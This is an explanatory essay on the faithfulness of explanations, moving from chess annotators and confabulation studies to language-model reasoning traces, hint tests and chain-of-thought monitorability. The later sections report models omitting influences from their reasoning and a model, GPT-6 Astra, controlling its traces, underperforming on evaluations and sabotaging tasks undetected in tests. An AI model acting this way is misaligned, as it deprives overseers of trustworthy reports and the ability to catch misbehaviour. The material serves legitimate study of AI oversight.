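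To connect an internal concept to the engine's final move, an annotator needs to repeat the intervention during the search. The annotator would weaken the network's internal king-safety concept every time it evaluates a position, run the usual number of visits, and check whether the engine chooses a different move. A second run with random changes of the same size would be the control. If the engine still plays the same move, the concept may have affected the network's first guess without determining the final move.

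In an alpha-beta engine that uses a neural network, such as current versions of Stockfish, a probe should read the network's activations at the leaf that supplied the score and at the leaf that refuted the alternative. King safety could be easy to detect in the activations for the position on the board and still have no bearing on either score.

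## Estimate how often the stories are made up

Editing a position or changing a network's activations tests one explanation of one move. A reader of annotated games may want to know how often, in general, annotators are wrong when they explain why an engine chose a move.

No study seems to have measured how often human annotators make up their explanations. One may exist, but it would be unusual, since few of the chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed measured faithfulness at all. Famous cases don't help much. Kasparov's team probably explained Deep Blue's arbitrary rook move wrongly, but people retell that story because the explanation was wrong, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

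### Why the published figures are not this rate

Hebbar and colleagues report error rates for claims about the board in comments written by language models. Similar figures for human annotators would still not show how often their stories are wrong about the engine. Suppose 20 of 100 stories rest on a false claim about the board. Nearly all of those 20 will also be wrong about the engine, apart from a few where the engine made the same mistake. Anywhere from none to all of the other 80 could be wrong about the engine too. The share of stories that rest on false claims about the board is therefore only a rough minimum for the share that are wrong about the engine.

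The scores that Press and Golubev give to explanations don't measure faithfulness, so subtracting their average score from 100 doesn't give the share of made-up stories. Agreement between masters doesn't measure faithfulness either, because players who learned from the same books may give the same wrong reason.

Any estimate also depends on which stories it counts. Published notes often leave it unclear whether "White gets the safer king" explains why the move is good or why the engine chose it, so a study would have to ask annotators directly for the engine's reason.

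### Reasons people give for their own choices

The closest evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to explain their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

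Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, so they name a cause that seems plausible. In several of the experiments, outside observers who had only read a description named much the same causes as the participants.

Someone annotating an engine's move is an outside observer who draws plausible causes from chess theory. If the engine's evaluation does respond to king safety, an annotator who guesses king safety will often be right without knowing anything about the search. Nisbett and Wilson mainly studied situations where people would not suspect the real cause, so their results show that plausible guesses can fail badly, but not how often they fail in ordinary cases.

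Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect known as choice blindness. One participant mentioned liking the earrings, although the face they had originally chosen wore none.

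The reasons people gave after a swap were about as specific and confident as their reasons for real choices. If the same is true of chess annotators, a detailed and confident story is no more likely to be faithful than a vague one.

The share of unnoticed swaps doesn't measure how often people confabulate in everyday life, when nobody swaps the photographs. Some of the reasons were also general enough to fit both faces. The method is still useful because it creates cases where the experimenter knows that a stated reason can't have caused the choice.

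### What chess players report and where they look

Chess players can also be wrong about what they are doing while they think. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet summarize two studies they published in 2008. Einstellung is the tendency of a familiar idea to keep people from finding a better one. The researchers gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shorter one. One was a well-known five-move pattern called a smothered mate, in which a knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

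All the players quickly found the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters and 18 per cent of the Masters found the shorter mate, which took three moves. None of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups, found it. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it. They estimated that the familiar idea had lowered the players' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

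To find out why, the researchers tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Once again, the players who had both solutions available missed the shorter one. They said they had searched for alternatives, but they kept looking back at the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter solution.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found much the same pattern of eye movements but less conflict with what players said. The study tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In one problem, a familiar-looking bishop move was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere.

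In interviews afterwards, the players' accounts broadly fitted these patterns. Most said they had considered the familiar move first. The nine experts said they had ruled out a checkmate there before looking at the rest of the board. Of the sixteen players who chose the bishop move, six had not ruled out a checkmate, although there wasn't one. The interviewers had outlined the relevant part of the board, which may have helped the players remember.

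Sheridan and Reingold also warn that looking time alone can exaggerate the effect, since a player may look back at the same corner to work out how a move elsewhere would affect it. Because eye movements are an imperfect record of thought, the mismatch in the earlier study is suggestive rather than conclusive. The effect also has limits, as every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

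Annotators could easily make a similar mistake, although neither study asked anyone to explain an engine's move. Someone who notices an attack on the king may keep finding details that support it and miss a quiet refutation on the other side of the board. A plausible but wrong story may be harder to recognize than a blunder, because nothing on the board shows that it is wrong.

### Fitting the description to a known move

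Willy Hendriks, an International Master and chess trainer, made a related criticism of chess books in *Move First, Think Later* (New In Chess, 2012). According to the publisher's summary, he thinks players of all strengths look at candidate moves before making a plan. A reader might take this to mean that players always find the move first and invent the plan afterwards.

Hendriks's own position is less extreme. In passages quoted in *John Watson Book Review #103*, he says there is no fixed order and that "it all happens at the same time". In his view, a feature of the position matters only if it comes with an effective move. For example, players don't notice a weak pawn on f7 without also seeing a move that attacks it.

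He criticizes authors more strongly, saying that they already know the best move in the position they have chosen, adapt their description of the position to that move, and then present the move as if it followed from the description.

Hendriks cites a collection of chess sayings by the grandmaster Andrew Soltis that advises players to look for a good move and not worry about finding the best one. A few pages later, it advises a player who sees a good move to look for a better one. Hendriks says that such contradictory sayings are useless as advice but can be great commentary in hindsight. An annotator with enough of them can easily find one to fit almost any move.

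Watson, a chess author, agrees with most of this but thinks the charge against authors is somewhat overstated. He points out that one of Hendriks's own examples seems to contradict his argument. When a pupil missed a strong bishop move, Hendriks explained that the pupil first needed to see another bishop's indirect attack on the black king, which puts a general observation before the move. Watson also defends a few simple routines, such as looking at every check, capture and direct threat. In a position where Hendriks says the only useful remark is the winning move itself, this routine leaves three serious candidates, including that move.

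Hendriks singles out the chess teacher Jeremy Silman for criticism. Silman, in *Move First Think Later*, his review of the book, replies that the theory is true of titled players, who have absorbed tens of thousands of patterns, but not of most people. He argues that beginners need rules to build on, even if every rule has exceptions, and that Hendriks and every grandmaster who annotates games use the same strategic terms as Silman does.

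The dispute is mainly about teaching, and Silman and Watson both make reasonable points about what helps a student. But Silman's remark about shared vocabulary also suggests that readers can't tell from an annotation whether its author thought of the plan or the move first. With an engine's move, the annotator usually sees the move before writing anything. This makes it easy to invent a reason, though a reason found afterwards can still be correct. To tell invented reasons from correct ones, a study needs predictions that the annotator can't adjust once the result is known.

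### Explanations with no basis in the system

Readers can't be relied on to notice made-up explanations. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested this with songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Eighty people each judged whether ten songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had generated the predictions themselves, without an AI, so that exactly half were correct.

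Half of the participants also received explanations, which had no basis in how the predictions were made. To produce them, the researchers picked a line of each song's lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why.

Only two of the 23 people who answered a question about plausibility called the explanations implausible, and three were unsure. The rest found them at least somewhat plausible or compared them to human reasoning, although five added that the AI lacked the information to judge well. One noticed that explanations of different songs contradicted each other. None pointed out that some explanations described the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

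However, the explanations didn't make people more likely to change their answers. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched only about 8 per cent of the time. Seven people with explanations and ten without switched at least once. The group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and the difference could be due to chance.

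Shymanski and colleagues tested their empty explanations with online workers who practised chess puzzles about forks and pins and then solved new ones without help. One group saw only the recommended moves. Another also saw the empty explanations, and a third saw useful reasons, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once.

The three groups were about equally satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation does not affect satisfaction, which fits their data, though a survey of 96 people could have missed a modest difference. They also claim in their abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, but people who received none were no less satisfied than the others.

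Performance differed more. Each puzzle's score was

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

In the final test, the group with useful reasons averaged 0.129 and the group with empty ones averaged 0.102. A player who needed two moves would score 0.129 by taking 30 seconds and 0.102 by taking 48 seconds. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but the group without explanations averaged 0.110, which wasn't significantly different from either.

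Shymanski and colleagues also cite a small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised users' trust about as much as real ones. The evidence that baseless explanations increase trust is therefore mixed, but there is better evidence that people accept them as plausible or rate them no lower than useful ones. So a survey asking chess players whether an annotation sounds right would miss many of the made-up stories.

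### A proposed study

The following study is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It borrows the idea behind the swapped photographs by mixing an engine's moves with moves chosen for no strategic reason.

1. The researchers pick 100 positions from real games, each with at least five sound moves. A move counts as sound if it costs less than 10 points of winning chance compared with the engine's best. They record the engine's move and draw one of the other sound moves at random.
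2. Each annotator receives a mixture of engine moves and random ones, from different positions. The annotators know that the mixture contains both but not which is which, and they can answer "no particular reason".
3. For each move, the annotator writes why the player chose it and names the alternative that the reason is supposed to rule out.
4. Before anyone runs the engine, the annotator commits to two predictions. One is an edit to the position that should make the engine switch to the alternative, and the other is a similar edit that should leave its choice unchanged.
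5. Someone who hasn't read the stories runs the engine on both edited positions, with the settings from the original run.

A story about an engine move fails if either prediction is wrong. An annotator who understands chess but not experiments may need help designing the edits, but must get it before the test. Stories that fail can then be counted as made up, or confabulated, though the test may be wrong about some of them.

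The random moves measure how readily annotators supply reasons. If they gave a specific reason for 90 per cent of the engine's moves and 85 per cent of the random ones, their explanation of a move would be almost no evidence that the player had a strategic reason for it.

Random moves need a different prediction, because an edit can seem to confirm a false story about them. Suppose the random draw picks a knight move, and the annotator writes that White chose it because no pawn can chase the knight away. If the researchers add a black pawn that can chase it away, the move may no longer be sound, in which case the draw can't pick it. The prediction that White won't play the move then comes true, even though the original choice was random.

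Instead, annotators could predict how often the same player would repeat the move in ten runs. A player that picks at random from four sound moves would repeat its choice a quarter of the time on average, while a stable engine would do so nearly every time. An annotator who predicts ten repeats for both can't tell a random choice from a stable one.

### Work out the rate

Suppose 30 of the 100 stories about engine moves fail. With another 100 stories, the number would probably be different, so the researchers should report an interval. Wilson's formula gives a good one for a share p of n stories:

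(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, the interval runs from 21.9 to 39.6 per cent.

The share of stories that fail the test can differ from the share that are made up, because the test makes mistakes. A made-up story can pass if the edit changes the engine's move through an unrelated side effect, and a faithful story can fail if a second reason was enough to support the same move. The test's sensitivity is the share of made-up stories that fail, and its specificity is the share of faithful stories that pass.

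Suppose the sensitivity is 80 per cent and the specificity 90 per cent. The corrected rate is

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70

or about 29 per cent. To check this, take 100 stories of which 28.6 are made up. The test catches 80 per cent of those, or 22.9, and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the 71.4 faithful ones, or 7.1. Together that makes 30.

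The correction is small here only because the test wrongly rejects about as many faithful stories as the number of made-up ones it wrongly accepts. Correcting other results from the same test changes them much more.

| Stories that fail, out of 100 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 60 | 71% |

If only ten stories fail, the test's errors could account for all of them. The correction also widens the interval. Correcting both ends gives about 17 to 42 per cent, even if the researchers know the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

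The researchers would have to estimate both from stories they already know to be true or made up. An engine with a handcrafted evaluation function could provide these. The researchers would use the record and reruns with altered weights to identify some reasons that decided the engine's choice and others that made no difference. They would then write both kinds in an annotator's style and put them through the same test.

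This calibration needs almost as much data as the main study. If 45 of 50 faithful stories pass the test, the estimated specificity is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 79 to 96 per cent. If 30 per cent of stories in the main sample fail and the test's sensitivity is 80 per cent, the corrected rate of made-up stories ranges from about 15 to 34 per cent across that interval, before allowing for sampling error in the main sample.

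The number of annotators matters too, because some will make up reasons more often than others. If each annotator writes m stories and the results for one person's stories have a correlation of r, the study is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent stories. Ten annotators with ten stories each and a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 53 independent stories. The interval for the failure rate then grows to about 19 to 43 per cent.

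The researchers would need about 660 independent stories to estimate a corrected rate near 30 per cent to within 5 points, even with a perfectly calibrated test. The result would apply only to the engine, kind of position and group of annotators studied. Grandmasters explaining an engine with a handcrafted evaluation function might explain its moves faithfully much more often than club players explaining a neural network, so a study would need enough stories from each group to compare them.

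## Check a model's written reasoning against the move it then makes

An annotator explains a move after someone else has chosen it, so the explanation can't have affected the choice. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before it commits to an answer, so it can affect which move the model chooses. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each from all the text before it, including its own. If a trace contains the sentence "the bishop move loses a piece", that sentence is part of the input for computing the move.

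A trace is still an incomplete record of what produced the move. Most of the computation takes place in the network's activations, and the model may favour a move before writing anything about it. A checker therefore has to change the text to test whether it affected the move. The checker also has to test whether the text omits other influences on the move, which is easiest when the checker has put one in the prompt.

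### Turn traces into search trees

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning traces of language models playing four-in-a-row, a simple board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty cell. Language models have seen a great deal of chess and Go in training and may play them partly from memory, which is less likely with this game.

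The researchers entered 27 models in a tournament in which every pair played four games. Full traces were available for 14 of the models, 9,696 traces in all. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves mentioned in it, with the model's candidate moves at the first ply, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. For example, a model might consider one cell along with two replies to it, and another cell without any reply.

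To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. The person's tree and GPT-5's were identical in 75.0 per cent of cases and equally deep in 98.6 per cent, and when they differed, it was typically by one move. GPT-5 missed 16 per cent of the moves at the fourth ply, compared with 3 per cent at the first. But it wrongly added about as many as it missed, so its errors shouldn't make the trees look much shallower than they are.

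The trees were shallow anyway, with the deepest line in a trace averaging 1.78 plies across the models and from 1.00 to 3.48 for single models. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of four to six plies for people playing the same game. They had to infer this from the players' moves, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only moves that a model wrote down. Leela's network uses information about its own next move without writing anything, so a language model might also look further ahead than its trace shows.

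### Four rules for predicting the move

The researchers next asked which use of the tree best predicts the move. They scored positions with a formula that counts each side's lines of two, three and four pieces and credits pieces near the centre. They compared four rules that differ only in which positions they score.

The full-tree rule applies minimax to the tree in the trace, so the formula scores only the positions at the ends of the lines. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move. The two rules can give different results, as the two-move tree from the chess example shows.

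| Move | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| B | +1.0 | −0.3 |

The full-tree rule picks A and the myopic rule picks B. If a model writes down the reply that refutes B but still plays B, only the myopic rule predicts its move.

The discount rule mixes the two. The value of a position s is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · (score of s itself) + γ · (minimax value of the positions below s)

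This rule is the same as the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1. In the example, B stays ahead until γ reaches 0.25. The no-tree rule scores every legal move without using the trace, including moves that don't appear in it.

Each rule turns its values into probabilities, using the same formula as the chess saliency maps. In the example, B has a probability of 57 per cent under the myopic rule and 29 per cent under the full-tree rule. The researchers fitted the formula's weights separately for each model and rule, and compared the probabilities the rules gave to the moves each model played.

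The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable trees. On turns where the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search fitted people's moves better.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more general scoring formula, in case the original one favored the myopic rule. The myopic rule still did better for every model, though γ rose to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. They treat these as small weights, but 0.44 is large enough for the discount rule to choose A in the example above.

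The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage because it often has to compare a position where the opponent has replied with one where the opponent hasn't. The traces transcribed by hand contained about 800 candidate moves but fewer than 190 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no reply. Suppose a trace gives a reply to move A that leaves the score at +0.6, and also mentions a move C that scores +0.65 with no reply. The full-tree rule picks C only because the trace gives no reply to it, while the myopic rule picks A. If the model plays A, the turn counts for the myopic rule, even if the model considered the reply and found it harmless. The formula includes a weight for whose turn it is, which can offset part of this, but some of the 1,236 turns may still be cases like this one.

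The trees did help to predict moves, since the myopic rule beat the no-tree rule. The gain was largest for models that considered few candidates. For those models, much of the decision lies in which moves get into the trace, and the trace can't explain why a move is missing. If move C never appears, for example, a reader can't learn from the trace why the model preferred A to C.

### Delete part of the trace

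A rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chose them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, returned the rest to the model that wrote the trace as its own finished reasoning, and made it answer immediately.

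The researchers always removed the paragraphs that announce the final decision, because the model could have copied the move from there. When they removed only these paragraphs, the move changed in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The table gives the percentage of turns in which the move changed after further deletions, for each of the three models.

| What else the researchers removed | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest rejected branch |
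|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| All but paragraphs that mention only the candidate move | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| All but those and paragraphs that mention only replies | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

The trace clearly affected which move the models chose. Removing everything about the chosen move often changed the choice, while removing a large rejected branch almost never did, so losing text alone doesn't explain the changes. But the models still played the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of turns after its whole branch was removed. They could apparently find it again from the board, or from the list of threats at the start of the trace, which the researchers had left in.

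Putting back the paragraphs about the candidate move removed most of the effect, and putting back the replies as well made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper lines have a negligible effect on the choice. The experiment by itself supports only the narrower claim that the model may no longer need a deep line once it has written its verdict. The line could still have determined that verdict. Suppose a trace works through three plies and then adds, "So this cell is safe." That sentence mentions only the candidate move, so the researchers would put it back, which would also restore the result of the calculation they had deleted.

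A stricter test would delete the deep line before the model writes its verdict, then let the model continue the trace from there. If the verdicts stayed the same, that would show the line had not affected them. Even without that test, the prediction results and the deletions have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, so these models probably made little use of the deeper lines they wrote, at least in this game.

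### Models the study couldn't include

The companies behind closed models show only a summary of the trace, which omits intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues therefore had to leave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro out of every analysis of traces, although all three played in the tournament. The 14 models they could analyse were mostly open ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

All 27 also predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares. Newer models may write longer lines and act on them. The researchers published their code and game records, so anyone can repeat the work on a newer open model. For a closed model, only the developer can repeat it with full reasoning traces.

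### Plant a hint and look for it in the trace

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 how to detect when a model's written reasoning omits a cause of its answer. They added a bias to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The bias shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their written reasoning (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

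A checker could do the same with a game by adding "a grandmaster recommends the bishop move" to the prompt. If the model switches to the bishop move and the trace gives only chess reasons, the trace has left out something that changed the choice. Asking several times without the hint would help rule out chance, since the model may sometimes switch without it.

In 2025, a team led by a different Chen ran this test on two reasoning models. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

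Young extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion less often than average, at 53.9 per cent.

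These rates depend on the method used to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer, but a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

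Whether a model acknowledges an influence can depend even more on the kind of influence than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints because they conflict with its own working, and has no such reason to mention helpful ones. If so, tests that use only misleading hints will overstate how often traces mention helpful ones.

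In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models, including several closed ones, in December 2025, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The table shows how often each model mentioned the hint without special instructions to do so.

| Model | Hint mentioned (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 7.9 |
| Sonar Reasoning | 8.0 |
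| Grok 4 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (few trials) | 57.1 |

These figures aren't comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every question with a hint, whether or not the model followed it. Suppose a hint appears in 100 questions and changes 30 answers. The model mentions it in 12 of those 30 cases and in 8 of the other 70. Young's method gives 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, and Mehta's gives 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. A model that ignores a hint has no influence to report, so a low rate in the table doesn't necessarily mean its reasoning is unfaithful.

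Mehta also searched the models' responses for particular words. For closed models, the responses were probably the visible explanations rather than the full reasoning traces, and Young's results suggest that the two differ greatly.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the overall rate only from 20.7 to 21.8 per cent, which could be chance. Telling them to check for hints and report them raised it to 100 per cent, but in a control without hints, 68.2 per cent of responses still counted as reporting one. Mehta takes these as false reports. Some may instead be counting errors, because the search terms included "hint" and "notice", and a model that correctly wrote "I notice no hints" would match both.

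### Unwritten causes inside the network

A hint test can find only the omissions that a researcher planted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for other omissions in five small open models. They had each model answer questions both directly and after writing a reasoning trace, and kept the cases where the two answers agreed. They then identified the features that were active both times using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

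Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other active features. So the model used some of the same computation to write its reasoning and to answer directly, and this shared computation contributed to the direct answer. However, some of the features that affected the answer were never put into words in the written reasoning.

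Overlap alone was a poor predictor of the effect on the answer. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8 per cent more likely than usual to have an above-average effect. The largest of these models has only nine billion parameters, so the details may not hold for much larger ones.

### An incomplete trace can still be useful

Bowen Baker and colleagues answer that an incomplete trace can still be informative. As Young summarizes their argument, a trace doesn't have to mirror the internal computation as long as it correlates with the behaviour someone wants to detect. Someone watching for cheating may need only one sentence that reveals it, while someone who wants to know why a model played a move needs the main reasons.

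Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures it with a second model that reads the traces and flags misbehaviour:

monitorability = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of harmless runs not flagged)

A monitor that flags 80 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it wrongly flags every harmless run. The score can be high even when most traces leave out much of what produced the answer.

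Repeated runs help for the same reason. If a model mentions a hint in 40 per cent of the cases where it used it, a single trace will probably omit the hint. Ten independent traces would include at least one mention 99.4 per cent of the time. Real runs are less independent, because models hardly ever mention some kinds of influence. Still, incomplete traces are better for showing that a model habitually uses a hint than for ruling out that it used one in a particular answer.

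OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers, but that this may not last as training methods change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), an earlier position paper by researchers from many of the main AI companies and institutes, called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile".

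### GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, this was less true of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace and better at controlling what the trace contains. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was "significantly lower" than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

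To measure how well models can control their written reasoning, OpenAI asked them to alter it in specified ways. For reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. The test doesn't show how often Astra alters its reasoning unprompted. In some of the successful simulated attacks, there was no reasoning trace, only a series of tool calls.

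In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, because a model can leave a calculation out of its written reasoning only if it can do the calculation without writing it down.

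A design change may make more such calculations possible. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has altered its models so they can compute for longer before writing each token, which may leave less of the reasoning in the text. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

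In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measuring how well models reason without a trace and how well they control one. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control. They call both measures imperfect, but expect models' traces to become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra fits that expectation. Its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

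## Check a model's later explanation of its own decision

A language model can also explain an answer after giving it. Unlike a reasoning trace, this self-explanation comes too late to affect the answer. The model is in much the same position as someone annotating an engine's move, except that it is explaining its own choice. It may have information about that choice that an outside annotator lacks, or it may be working out a plausible reason afterwards, as annotators do.

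### Claude's account of 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. They asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5.

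Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel routes, neither of which carried a 1. One made a rough estimate, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, much as a person might recall an entry from an addition table. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

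The researchers traced these routes with a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They train a "replacement model" that swaps parts of the original network for components that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and to each other. They can test the graph by changing a feature and seeing what happens to the output. In one test, the model was completing an academic citation whose year depended on the same kind of sum. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if that feature supplies the last digit.

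Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. The method could therefore have missed a carrying step. But the test with the citation is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit route.

Claude's account was partly right, since both methods add the 6 and the 9, but it was wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from. Carrying the 1 does explain why 95 is the correct sum, so the account resembles a chess comment that gives a valid reason for a move but doesn't describe how the engine chose it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

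This example covers only one sum, and a person needs several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Estimating how often self-explanations are faithful requires a faster test.

### Predict the next answer from the explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then sees a description of another patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts the first model's answer for this patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model about the second patient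 and check both predictions against its answer.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related questions. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. They used existing data because invented variations can describe medically implausible patients.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

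(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them. The gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 per cent, so the explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors. A rise from 85 to 95 per cent would be a gain of 67 per cent. The gain is negative if the explanations make the predictions worse. Cui and colleagues' share of possible gain in the chess puzzles works the same way, except that it uses the engine's score instead of perfect accuracy.

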